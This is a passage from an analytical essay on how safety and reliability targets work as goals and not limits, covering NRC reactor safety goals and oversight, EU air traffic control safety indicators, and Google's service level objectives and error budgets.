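In 1996 the advisory committee recommended making the core damage benchmark a fundamental safety goal, alongside the two from 1986. NRC staff set out the arguments in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (1997). The public would probably understand a goal about meltdowns better than one about fractions of cancer risk. The calculation is also less uncertain, because it leaves out what happens after the core melts, which is hard to model. And a core damage goal would show that the NRC wants to prevent such accidents even when containment holds and nobody outside is hurt.

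The main objection was that the new goal would be stricter than the old ones, so some plants that met the health objectives would fail it. A goal for core damage alone would also favour preventing accidents over containing them. For example, if a plant just met the core damage benchmark and half of its core damage accidents led to a large early release, such releases would be five times as frequent as the release benchmark allows. Staff already used the 1-in-10,000 figure in practice, so they said making it a goal would change little and advised waiting.

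By the time of a public workshop in November 1999, revising the policy still had no strong support. The NRC's *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) reports that a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, expected revised goals to be used to relax regulation and doubted that the risk calculations were valid. Industry representatives feared that promoting the surrogates would create a much more conservative safety goal. Both sides evidently expected the number to affect what plants had to do, whatever the NRC called it.

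Staff then proposed a compromise in which the NRC would adopt a qualitative goal that severe core damage should not occur and keep 1 in 10,000 as a subordinate benchmark. In June 2000 the commissioners rejected even the qualitative goal, but they approved several smaller changes and told staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. The NRC's *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) contains the resulting draft, which the commissioners declined to issue because they wanted to wait for more progress on the use of risk information in regulation. As of August 2025 the policy statement had not changed since 1986.

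### What a goal does that a limit does not

Suppose a plant updates its risk assessment and finds that its core damage frequency is 2 in 10,000. Because the benchmark is a goal and not a limit, this result does not put the plant in violation or require the NRC to act. It gives the NRC a reason to look for improvements, but does not by itself justify an order. The legal requirement is still adequate protection, which the NRC presumes a plant provides by complying with the regulations. These mostly concern matters such as design, testing and maintenance.

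A limit would mostly constrain plant operators, but the goals also restrain the NRC. Under its backfit rule, the NRC can require safety improvements beyond adequate protection at an existing plant only if they increase safety substantially and the increase justifies the cost. The commissioners said in 1990 that the safety goals define "how safe is safe enough" and show how far to go when proposing improvements. The operator of a plant with a comfortably low calculated risk therefore has a good argument against further upgrades.

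Low numbers also give operators more room to change equipment and procedures. Under guidance that staff proposed in 1997, a plant above either surrogate benchmark should request only licence changes that reduce the relevant risk or leave it unchanged, while plants below the benchmarks have more flexibility. This makes the surrogate partly a target. The operator that wants the flexibility typically also supplies the risk assessment, and the plant assessments operators had completed by 1995 varied in quality. That gives some support to Public Citizen's concern, although it isn't evidence that anyone has manipulated a result.

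The best argument for keeping the numbers as goals is that the calculations are too uncertain to settle a licensing case, which is the reason the commissioners gave in 1990 for not using the numbers as licensing standards. The drawback is that no calculated risk, however high, automatically requires action. In 1998 the advisory committee suggested adding an upper limit. The NRC would act immediately if the risk was above the limit, weigh costs and benefits if it was between the limit and the goal, and do nothing if it was below the goal. Staff replied that the backfit rule already had a similar structure. That was largely true, but the rule has no numerical threshold for immediate action.

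Other countries have made different choices. Gordon and colleagues list criteria for core damage at existing plants, including these:

| Country | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | objective |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | objective |
| Switzerland | 1 in 10,000 | limit, set in law |
| Switzerland | 1 in 100,000 | objective |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | objective |
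| Netherlands | 1 in 1 million | limit |
| Germany | none | |

The Dutch limit is numerically 100 times as strict as the American objective, but countries differ in what their calculations include, and leaving out earthquakes or shutdown periods gives lower results. Britain's approach is closer to the advisory committee's idea. Its regulator sets two levels for the annual risk of death off-site, an upper one of 1 in 10,000 and a lower one of 1 in 1 million. New facilities should at least meet the upper level, and the regulator generally does not seek further improvements below the lower one. It uses both levels to guide decisions, not as strict limits.

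The Netherlands also limits how often accidents may happen according to how many people they kill, which the American numbers do not. For accidents with more than ten deaths, the maximum annual frequency is 0.001 ÷ n², where n is the number killed, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times as rare. An accident that kills 100 people, for example, may happen at most once in 10 million years.

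### Colours and responses in the Reactor Oversight Process

A risk assessment mainly describes a plant's design. In 1987 the advisory committee wanted a separate objective for how well people operate the plant, but left that objective "to be developed". The Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in April 2000, measures performance in operation. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), it replaced an assessment system that people saw as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency.

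The process covers seven areas, called cornerstones, which include preventing events that upset the reactor, keeping safety equipment ready, protecting workers from radiation and guarding against sabotage. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, and NRC inspectors add their own findings. Each result gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. For many reactor safety findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the core damage frequency. An increase below 1 in a million per year is green, and one above 1 in 10,000 is red. The NRC therefore uses this surrogate to judge how serious a fault was, as well as how safe a plant is overall.

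A table called the Action Matrix sets out how the NRC responds to the colours. A plant with only green results gets the baseline inspections that every plant gets. A white result brings an extra inspection to check that the operator has found and fixed the cause. More serious results bring larger inspections and attention from more senior officials, and in the worst cases the NRC can keep the plant shut. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best category and five were in the next, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

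The NRC also grades how well it runs the process each year. Its *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) reports 12 green, two yellow and three red results on 17 metrics. One of the reds was for completing the baseline inspections. The NRC attributes most of the poor grades to the government shutdown in late 2025, which is plausible. But all five metrics below green concern staffing, inspections completed or reports issued, and an agency could score well on all of them while its inspectors missed an important fault. The NRC also suspended its annual report to its commissioners on these assessments for 2024 and 2025, though it did publish the summary.

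### Counting emergency shutdowns

One indicator is the number of unplanned scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about 80% of a year. It includes automatic scrams and those that operators start by hand. More than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red.

The industry worried that this might make operators hesitate to scram a reactor manually. At a plant that has had three scrams in its last 7,000 hours, a fourth would turn the indicator white and bring in inspectors. An operator there who sees an ambiguous alarm might wait a few minutes to see whether the problem clears up, when the safe choice is to shut down.

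Counting both manual and automatic scrams reduces the incentive to delay a manual scram, because an automatic scram a few minutes later would count the same. Waiting improves the score only if the problem goes away on its own, though the indicator still rewards that gamble. If the indicator left out manual scrams, operators would have a reason to shut down early, which is usually the safer error. But the NRC would then have a less complete count of the events that upset reactors, and a plant could keep its score green by scramming manually before an automatic scram occurred.

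NRC staff report that plants have averaged about half as many scrams per year since 2020 as in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. The count alone can't show whether plants had fewer problems or operators became more reluctant to shut down. Staff also found that accident precursors, which are events and equipment failures that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since the precursor count includes failed safety equipment even when no scram occurs, reluctance to shut down is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. It could still have affected individual decisions, which would be hard to detect if the plant recovered.

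### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, probably for years, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have lost cooling water quickly and had to rely on its emergency systems.

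The plant's performance indicators were green before the discovery. One of them compared leakage from the cooling system with the limit in the plant's licence, but it counted only leakage from known sources, and nobody had traced the small nozzle leak. No indicator covered the other signs, such as rust clogging the filters of radiation monitors inside the containment building. The NRC had also asked owners of similar plants to check for cracked nozzles, and had let Davis-Besse run until February 2002, later than it had originally wanted the inspection done.

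A risk assessment would have missed the danger too, because analysts who didn't know about the hole would have assumed an intact lid. The problem was mostly incomplete coverage rather than gaming, since the leakage indicator could be accurate without revealing the corrosion. The inspections that should have filled the gap depended partly on what the plant's operator told the NRC, and the operator later admitted that employees had misled the agency about earlier inspections of the lid.

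The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC rated the failure red and ordered regular inspections of reactor lids at similar plants. It also strengthened its checks for boric acid corrosion and later gave more weight to safety culture, meaning how people in an organisation treat safety concerns. These changes relied more on inspectors examining equipment and asking questions than on new thresholds for the existing indicators.

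### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The commissioners approved the first set of changes in January 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Several white results together no longer move a plant into the third response category. This reduces the regulatory consequences of a fourth scram, but it also means that a run of moderate problems in different parts of a plant may not trigger a broader inspection. Inspectors still follow up white findings that operators identify themselves, but these findings no longer count in the Action Matrix, which gives operators less reason to hide a problem.

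A larger revision followed on 25 March. Annual baseline inspection time at a typical plant is to fall by 38%, from about 2,000 hours to 1,245 (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) for that decision also reduces a major engineering inspection from every year to every three years. In April the commissioners decided that plant operators would lead the mock attacks that test their own security, with the NRC observing, after a transition that ends by 2028 (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

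Staff justified the cuts in inspection time with the record since 2000. Scrams and precursors had declined, and the average number of indicators worse than green fell by 86% between 2000–2014 and 2015–2024. Inspection findings worse than green fell by about 70%, partly because the security thresholds changed. Inspection time had fallen by only 7%, so staff argued that oversight had not been reduced in line with the plants' improvement. They gave less weight to green findings because the number of these had shifted with inspectors' interpretation of what was worth recording.

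This is good evidence that the plants have improved, but weaker evidence that they need less inspection. The improvement happened while inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year at a typical plant, and nobody has comparable data for 1,245 hours. Staff also judged some inspection procedures less favorably because they had found few problems, though they acknowledged that an inspection can be useful even when it finds nothing. To limit the risk, they kept at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant and continued to cover all the original areas.

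Two of the cuts relate to the earlier cases. NRC staff recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem at Davis-Besse, citing survey data and industry performance. They also dropped the separate procedure for verifying the indicators that operators report, and moved its main elements into other inspections. Past checks had found few errors, and very few of those changed a plant's response category. The decision is reasonable on cost, but the health department also saw no problem with the English ambulance figures until inspectors examined the records.

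Most of the indicators remain in place. NRC staff planned to replace them with a broader set, but dropped the wholesale revision after industry representatives said the agency already had access to the plant data it needed. Staff instead intended to review the existing indicators one by one, starting in January 2026. An indicator that is green at almost every plant can still reveal a sudden decline, but it does little to distinguish a good plant from an excellent one.

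A proposed change to the rules on radiation doses would shift the balance between judgement and numbers more directly. The current rules require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. In 2026 the NRC proposed replacing that principle with requirements focused on the limits themselves, because the open-ended duty could add cost without a measurable safety benefit. The change would give operators a clearer rule but less reason to reduce doses already within the limits.

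NRC chairman Ho Nieh says in Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) that the oversight process "is designed to evolve". The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, warns that the wider reforms must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independence. The commissioners have asked staff to assess the combined effects of the changes by December 2028. They have also allowed staff to adjust inspections again if safety performance declines significantly, but their decision does not set a numerical threshold for a significant decline.

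## European air traffic control: safety indicators on a five-year cycle

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart and keep runways clear for landings and takeoffs. Most EU countries have one main provider of this service, and airlines crossing the country's airspace have to use it. Because the providers face little competition, the EU sets them targets for cost, delay, the directness of routes and safety. Each set of targets lasts for a fixed reference period, currently five years.

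The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/317* sets out the main rules. It aims for cheaper and more efficient flights "while maintaining an optimum safety level", which it does not define. The only binding safety target concerns how well each air traffic service provider manages safety, which the provider assesses with a questionnaire. The EU also counts runway incursions and losses of separation between aircraft, but it sets no target for either.

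### A target for management but not for incidents

The list of indicators for the fourth reference period, 2025 to 2029, is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3128* (2024). It separates "key performance indicators", for which the EU sets targets, from indicators "for monitoring". These are the entries for safety:

| Indicator | How the EU measures it | Binding target |
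|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of safety management | level from A to D in each of five areas | yes |
| Runway incursions | incursions with a safety impact, divided by take-offs and landings | no |
| Losses of separation | losses with a safety impact, divided by hours of controlled flight | no |

A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer together than the prescribed minimum. The five areas of safety management are culture, policy, risk management, assurance (checking that the system works) and promotion (training staff and sharing lessons).

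Neither regulation explains this split in its recitals, the part of an EU law that gives its reasons. In 2019 the European Commission wrote that safety should carry no incentives "due to its overriding nature", but it was referring only to financial incentives. A provider may charge airlines slightly more after a year with few delays and must charge less after a bad one, but its safety level does not affect its charges. In 2024 the Commission added that data from monitored indicators will help it develop the scheme in later periods, so a monitored rate could eventually become a target.

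A better argument for the split, which neither set of recitals contains, is that a target for incidents would discourage people from reporting them. The figure a regulator sees is a product:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share reported.

Suppose a provider has 100 losses of separation in a year and its controllers report half of them. Managers then convince the controllers that nobody will punish an honest mistake. The next year there are 90 losses, and the controllers report 80% of them. The number of reported losses rises from 50 to 72, although the airspace has become safer. If the provider had a target for reducing reported losses, it would have missed it, and its managers would have scored better by leaving the controllers afraid to report.

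The design of the first reference period, 2012 to 2014, fits this concern. The *Explanatory Note to Decision No 2011/017/R* (2011), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists three safety indicators for those years. They covered the maturity of safety management, whether countries and providers graded the severity of incidents by a common method, and whether they had a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without being punished. The last two concern the quality of reporting rather than the number of incidents.

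Spain's provider, ENAIRE, does set targets on outcomes. Its *2025-2027 Service Charter* sets a falling ceiling on its "weighted safety level", an index that appears to combine incidents by severity. The ceiling was 13.3 for 2025 and drops to 12.15 in 2026 and 11 in 2027. The 2025 result was 11.641, already below the 2026 ceiling, though the index would also fall if fewer incidents were reported.

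The argument about reporting is weaker for incidents that software can detect from radar tracks. Leaving the rates without a target also means that a provider can meet its binding safety target while its runway incursions double. The scheme doesn't set a threshold for incursions either. The Performance Review Body, a group of experts that advised the Commission until 2025, points out in its *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4* (2023) that EASA deals with particular hazards through a separate process. Any response to a rise in incursions therefore depends on EASA or a national regulator acting outside the scheme.

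### How a provider earns its level

The Performance Review Body gives these definitions of the four levels:

| Level | State of the provider's safety processes |
|---|---|
| A: informal | not agreed across the organisation, and dependent on whoever has the task |
| B: defined | defined, but not yet fully implemented, documented or consistently applied |
| C: managed | fully documented and consistently applied |
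| D: assured | backed by evidence that staff apply them properly and that they deliver positive, measurable results |

Each year the provider answers a set of questions written by EASA. For each question, the provider picks the level that fits it best and supplies evidence, which the national supervisory authority verifies. According to LVNL's *Effectiveness of Safety Management*, the Dutch provider's validated answers then go to EASA and the Performance Review Body.

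The lowest answer in an area determines the level for the whole area. Safety risk management, for example, had three questions in the third reference period, so a provider with two answers at D and one at C was rated C. In the first period, EASA had combined the answers into weighted scores, which let a provider make up for a weak process with several strong ones. The newer rule prevents this, but the resulting level doesn't show how far a provider is from the target, so the Performance Review Body also publishes a score that counts how many questions meet the target. In 2022, 11 providers were one or two questions short of their targets, while eight still had to improve on all three risk management questions.

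Levels A to C describe whether a provider has sound processes and follows them. Only level D requires evidence of results, and that evidence need not be about how often aircraft come too close to each other. The level is therefore a proxy for safe operation and a leading indicator. The monitored rates offer a rough check on it. If a provider's level rises for years while its recorded losses of separation do not fall, either its staff have started reporting more or the processes do not help much.

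### From self-diagnosis to binding target

*Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* traces the questionnaire to a survey that EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, developed to help providers judge the maturity of their own systems. CANSO, the providers' trade association, still has a similar scheme alongside the EU's, and EASA has based recent versions of its questionnaire on CANSO's. CANSO (2025) describes its scheme as "strictly confidential" and says that EUROCONTROL assessors moderate the answers and providers use the results to compare themselves with others.

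A manager who fills in the confidential version has no reason to inflate her answers, because that would only hide problems from her own staff. In the EU version, the same answers determine whether the provider meets a binding target, and the result is public. EASA recognized the risk of inflated answers early and included guidance on answering honestly in 2011. The Performance Review Body's slides on the first period label the maturity scores "self assessment".

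Verification is the main protection against inflated scores, but the national authority that checks the answers also draws up the national performance plan, including the safety target, so it may prefer not to find that the provider has missed the target. The Performance Review Body has recommended that verification properly reflect what EASA and national inspectors find in their other oversight work. The EASA working group on the fourth period went further and proposed aligning the questionnaire's scoring with the tool EASA uses in its own assessments, so that EASA could compare the two sets of results and spot, for example, a provider that rates itself D while inspectors rate it B.

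None of this is evidence that providers have inflated their scores. They have no money at stake, so they also have less to gain from doing so than an English hospital manager whose job depended on star ratings. If a provider misses the target, the country or its supervisory authority has to apply measures it has defined itself.

### Scores near the ceiling

The scores may have been inflated, but they rose quickly. The EU set its first maturity targets for the second period, 2015 to 2019, at level C for safety culture and level D for the other four areas. In 2015, 30 of the 31 providers already met the safety culture target. By the end of 2019, all of them met it and 27 exceeded it, while 28 met the targets in the other areas. The Performance Review Body concluded that some targets, such as the one for safety culture, were "not challenging enough".

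The way the EU prepared the targets may have contributed to this. It set no EU-wide safety targets for the first period so that it could validate the indicators before relying on them. But EASA announced in 2011 that the EU intended to use the data from those years to set the next targets. A provider that expected this had a reason to rate itself modestly, because a low starting point would make the next target easier to meet. The regulators may equally well have been cautious.

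The response was to make the questionnaire harder. The Performance Review Body expected a provider's level to fall by about one when the new version came in for the third period, 2020 to 2024, and by about one again for the fourth. The targets have to be read with this in mind:

| Reference period | Risk management | Culture | Policy, assurance and promotion | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
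| 2012–2014 | none | none | none | original |
| 2015–2019 | D | C | D | earlier version |
| 2020–2024 | D | C | C | harder |
| 2025–2029 | D | C | C | harder again |

If an old D was roughly equivalent to a new C, then in 2020 the target for policy, assurance and promotion stayed about the same, and the targets for risk management and culture rose by a level. The table seems to show the EU relaxing its demands that year and then leaving them unchanged because it doesn't convert the old levels to the new ones. Most providers had met the old targets, but only 23 of 36 reached level C in the areas that required it in 2020, so the new questions may have been harder than expected.

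By 2022, 18 of the 36 providers had reached level D in risk management and 16 had met all their targets, ahead of plan. The Performance Review Body expected nearly all providers to meet their targets by 2024. For 2025, it assumed that a typical provider would drop back to C in risk management and B elsewhere, then have five years to rise one level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024), which sets the current targets, states that the values for this period and the previous one are not directly comparable.

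A harder questionnaire lets the indicator distinguish good providers from excellent ones again, but scores from before and after each five-yearly revision aren't directly comparable. Nobody can tell from the published levels whether European safety management is better now than in 2016. EASA and the Performance Review Body traced individual questions from the old version to the new one and found that some practices that used to earn a D would now earn a C. Asking a few providers to answer both versions in the same year would give a more reliable way to convert old scores to new ones.

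### What can change, and when

The European Commission gives two considerations for the length of a period. It should be long enough to give providers certainty for investment programmes that run over several years, and short enough for forecasts to remain accurate. Preparing for a period takes more than a year and a half, and settling a disputed plan can take longer still. These are the latest dates for each step, assuming that a country's first draft is complete:

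| Months from the start of the period | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 before | National authorities send the Commission cost data and traffic forecasts |
| 15 before | The Commission publishes a range for each EU-wide target and consults on it |
| 7 before | The Commission adopts the EU-wide targets |
| 3 before | Countries submit draft plans with national targets |
| 2 after | The Commission accepts a plan or asks for changes |
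| 5 after | The country submits a revised plan |
| 10 after | The Commission accepts the revised plan or opens a detailed examination |
| 15 after | The Commission accepts it or orders corrective measures |

The targets in a draft plan apply provisionally. National plans can put off reaching a target until the final year of the cycle. The European Commission noted that Romania's draft plan for 2025 to 2029 has its provider reaching the EU-wide target for risk management only in 2029, the year it falls due.

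The fourth period has run behind this timetable. The committee of national representatives gave a negative opinion on the EU-wide targets and an appeal committee gave no opinion, so the European Commission adopted them on its own authority in June 2024. The Performance Review Board, which has replaced the Performance Review Body, assessed revised national plans in *PRB Opinion n° 1-2026* (2026) in March 2026. The same month, *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/867* (2026) opened a detailed examination of Slovakia's revised plan, 15 months into the period rather than the ten in the timetable.

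During a period, a country can ask to change its targets if traffic in a calendar year differs from the forecast by at least 10%, or if expected delays shift by a set amount. It can also request a change if unforeseeable circumstances have made the plan's assumptions wrong to a significant and lasting extent. The Commission then has seven months to decide, and a new target cannot apply retroactively. If the Commission revises the EU-wide targets themselves, the 2019 regulation provides for starting a new reference period.

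The pandemic tested these rules almost as soon as the third period began in January 2020, grounding most flights within weeks. The Commission adopted a special regulation that November and replaced the EU-wide targets in 2021, the period's second year, but kept the period's original dates and left the safety targets unchanged. The Performance Review Body still considered the safety targets achievable and relevant, and explains that the maturity indicator is not designed to deal with individual safety issues. Because the indicator is not closely tied to daily operations, it needed no adjustment when most flights stopped, which is convenient for a five-year cycle, but it is also a poor guide to new dangers.

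### Stability against speed

Yearly monitoring is only slightly faster than the five-year cycle. The Performance Review Body's *PRB Annual Monitoring Report 2024* (2025) came out in October 2025, 21 months after the start of the year it covers. Changing the questionnaire takes longer. In January 2022 the Commission asked EASA to develop safety indicators for the fourth period, and the new version of the questionnaire took effect three years later. Nearly every provider met the 2015 target for safety culture in its first year, but the target stayed in place for another four years, when few providers still had to meet it.

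In return, providers know several years ahead what inspectors will ask for, and each period produces a series of comparable results. A new law replaced the scheme's founding provisions in 2024, but the European Commission explains that the old provisions continue to apply for the current, fourth period.

Investors' need for certainty is a better reason to fix cost targets for five years than to fix a safety questionnaire for that long. A separate reason to keep safety targets fixed is that if the EU raised them whenever most providers had met them, providers would have a reason to hold back, because early success would only bring a harder target. A long interval weakens that incentive. The EU could keep the maturity target fixed for five years and attach a threshold to the monitored rates, so that a sharp rise in runway incursions would lead to an inspection within months, but this would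 give providers some reason to report fewer incursions.

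## Google's service level objectives and error budgets

Large websites handle millions of requests a month, so their operators can revise a reliability measure within weeks, whereas the EU keeps its air traffic safety targets for five years. Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep the company's services running, turn the vague aim that users should find a service reliable into a percentage of requests that must succeed. They treat the failures this allows as a budget that developers may use up by launching new features. The method suits frequent, mild failures, such as a web page that won't load, but, as some of Google's own engineers now acknowledge, it does not suit losses that must never happen.

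### From a vague aim to a number

Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines three terms:

- A service level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests that succeed.
- A service level objective (SLO) is the value the indicator should keep to, such as 99.9%.
- A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences, such as a rebate, to meeting or missing the objective.

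Google's "objective" is therefore a number, and corresponds to what earlier sections called a service level. The qualitative aim that users should be happy with the service corresponds to a safety objective.

Google's *Implementing SLOs* calls customer happiness "a rather fuzzy concept" and recommends dividing the number of good events by the total number of events. For a home page, a good event might be a request that loads within 100 milliseconds. The team then has to decide where to measure this. The server's log takes the least work to use, but it misses requests that never reach the server. A test program that loads the page from outside catches those, but may miss a fault that affects only some users. Code in the page itself comes closest to measuring what users experience, but takes the most work to build.

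Google advises teams to begin with what users care about, because starting from what is easy to measure produces less useful objectives. But the later workbook allows teams to begin with whatever data they already have, provided they keep improving the measure.

### Who chooses the level

Google rejects 100% reliability as an objective. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, one step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before it, and a user whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. If a service with $1 million in revenue goes from 99.9% to 99.99%, it gains about $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less. This assumes that every request is worth the same.

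Three groups must agree on the objective. The product managers confirm that it is good enough for users, the developers promise to reduce risk if the service misses it, and the SREs confirm that they can maintain it without exhausting themselves. One person, usually the product manager, is then responsible for the objective and may trade reliability against new features. After buying YouTube in 2006, for example, Google set a lower objective for it than for its business products because YouTube was still changing quickly.

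At Google, the people who have to meet a service level help to set it, which gives them less reason to cheat than English ambulance trusts had, since the government imposed theirs. Users have no direct say, because the product manager decides on their behalf what they will tolerate.

The team records who approved the objective, the reasons for it and the date of the next review. Google suggests monthly reviews at first, then quarterly or less frequent ones once the objective proves suitable. Reviewers compare the indicator with other signs of trouble, such as support tickets. In one example, a service lost 10% of its error budget on a day with only five tickets and none of it on a day with 40, and both days deserve investigation.

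Google recommends a stricter objective if the service meets its current one but customers are unhappy. If the service misses its objective and customers are happy anyway, the objective can usually be loosened. This approach is sensible when the aim is customer satisfaction, but satisfaction is a poor guide to hidden dangers. For example, neighbours of the Davis-Besse reactor could not have complained about the hole in it before anyone had found it.

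### Spending the budget

The error budget is 100% minus the objective. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so an objective of 99.9% allows

0.001 × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes

of complete failure. If only one request in ten fails, the same budget lasts 432 minutes, or just over seven hours. Google mostly counts requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. On that basis, a service with 3 million requests may fail 3,000 of them.

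| Objective | Complete failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

The error budget is meant to settle an ongoing conflict between developers and SREs. Managers judge developers on how quickly they release new code and SREs on how rarely the service fails, so developers push for releases and SREs resist them. Under the budget, developers may release as long as some of it remains.

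*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows what happens as the error budget runs out. Thurgood uses a four-week window, but the rules work the same way over 30 days. Suppose a bad release takes the service down for 10 minutes on day 1. That uses 23% of the budget, and the team must investigate and fix the cause of any incident that uses more than 20%. Two 15-minute outages, on days 8 and 15, leave just 3.2 minutes, so the developers now have their own reasons to test more carefully. A 5-minute failure on day 20 brings the total to 45 minutes, which is over the budget, and all releases stop except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. Releases resume around day 31, when the first outage drops out of the 30-day window and the total falls to 35 minutes.

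Stopping releases is a good response because, by Thurgood's figure, changes cause roughly 70% of outages. The policy also states that the freeze is not a punishment, though developers who want to launch will still try to avoid it.

### Alerts on the rate of spending

Engineers need to hear about a problem before the budget is gone. The obvious alarm would go off whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes, but Google's *Alerting on SLOs* points out that it could sound 144 times a day at a service that still meets its objective. Google instead uses the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the rate that the objective allows. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at 1,000, which is a total outage, it lasts 43 minutes. Since 30 days contain 720 hours,

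share of budget spent = burn rate × hours ÷ 720.

These are the starting values that Google recommends for a 99.9% objective:

| Period | Burn rate | Failure rate | Budget spent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 2% | page an engineer at once |
| 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 5% | page an engineer at once |
| 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | open a ticket for the next working day |

In a total outage, the first page goes out after about 52 seconds. Errors that would take a month to use up the budget produce a ticket instead of a page. Google adds a second, shorter measurement period to each paging rule so that the alert stops soon after the fault ends.

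Alarms are no use when the objective is very high. A total outage would exhaust the error budget for a 99.999% objective in 26 seconds, before most monitoring systems had collected the data. The team therefore has to make such an outage very unlikely, for example by giving each new release to only 1% of users at first. If the release fails completely for those users, the budget lasts 43 minutes.

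### Planned outages at Chubby

Google treats an availability objective as "both a minimum and a maximum". Reliability far above the objective costs money, slows new features, and can mislead the people who depend on the service. Google's internal lock service, Chubby, keeps programs from changing the same thing at the same time. It failed so rarely that engineers on other teams built products that relied on it never failing.

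Chubby's SREs could not rewrite other teams' software, so they began to take Chubby down on purpose. A blog post, *Why Google Crashes their own Service*, illustrates this with made-up figures. If the objective is 99.995% and the service has achieved 99.9999%, the engineers use the difference for a deliberate outage, which would last about two minutes over 30 days. Any product that breaks during the outage has a fault that its developers can now fix before a longer, unplanned failure.

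Google Cloud describes a similar problem with a set of test servers that Google never meant for real services. The servers could be down for 48 hours before the support team had to look at them. Teams gradually began relying on them anyway, and a few hours of downtime caused "widespread consternation". Google now switches the servers off every quarter as an exercise.

Nobody would apply the maximum to injuries by allowing more drownings at a pool because there had been fewer than its council expected. A milder version of this reasoning does appear in safety regulation. NRC staff, for example, used the good record of American reactors to justify shorter inspections. The concern about over-reliance applies better to safety. If a hospital's triage software has never failed, the nurses may have forgotten how to work without it, and switching it off for an hour on a quiet, fully staffed morning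 would be a fairly safe way to find out.

### A tool for decisions, and how teams could game it

Google warns that without an agreed policy for what to do when the error budget runs out, the objective becomes "simply another KPI", a key performance indicator that people report and then ignore. Google also advises having as few objectives as possible. If a team can never win an argument about priorities by quoting an objective, it probably doesn't need that objective.

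Software does the counting, so no clerk can change a 9 to an 8, as some did at English ambulance trusts. But people still decide what the software counts. A team that wants to keep launching could make its error budget last longer, without falsifying anything, by continuing to measure success from the server log. If the network in front of the server fails, the lost requests never appear in the log and don't lower the success rate.

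The team could also argue about what used up the budget. Thurgood's policy lets engineers continue working on new features if a company-wide network problem caused the outage, or if users outside the objective's scope, such as load testers, consumed the budget. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they give the team a motive to blame the network. The policy partly guards against this by requiring reliability work when misclassified errors have hidden a missed objective, and by sending disputes to the chief technology officer. *Embracing Risk* is stricter and also counts network and data-centre failures against the budget.

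Averages can also hide bad results. In one of Google's examples, a typical request takes 50 milliseconds but 5% take 20 times as long, and the average barely shows changes in that slow group. Google therefore prefers percentiles, much as the NHS now does for ambulances. A total taken over all users can hide bad results too, and percentiles do not help with that. If 1,000 customers send equal numbers of requests, and the service fails all of one customer's requests for a month but no others, its availability is exactly 99.9%, which meets a 99.9% objective.

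### Harms that a budget cannot cover

An error budget assumes that some failures are acceptable and that failures are interchangeable. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a team may use its budget for "anything we want", as long as it stays within the total.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives 3 million answers a month, and its objective is that 99.9% of them should be harmless. Its error budget is then 3,000 harmful answers a month. If these are rude or mildly misleading, the budget is a sensible way to decide whether to improve the model or add features. But if one of them contains working instructions for a nerve agent, that answer uses only one three-thousandth of the budget and triggers no alert. The company could give severe failures more weight, but once a single failure exceeds the whole budget, the company has in effect banned it. The rule of three also implies that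 a clean record can't confirm that such a rare failure won't occur.

Google's example is an app that stores people's contacts. If some profile pictures fail to load, engineers fix the fault while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down. An availability budget is misleading here. It may not count the leak, because the server successfully delivered a page, but a 43-minute shutdown uses up the month's allowance.

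Low traffic causes a related problem. If a service gets ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% objective, its budget allows seven failures in 30 days, and each one triggers a page. Google says it may be worth investigating every failure if requests are valuable and nobody can retry them, but that in this case the alert comes too late.

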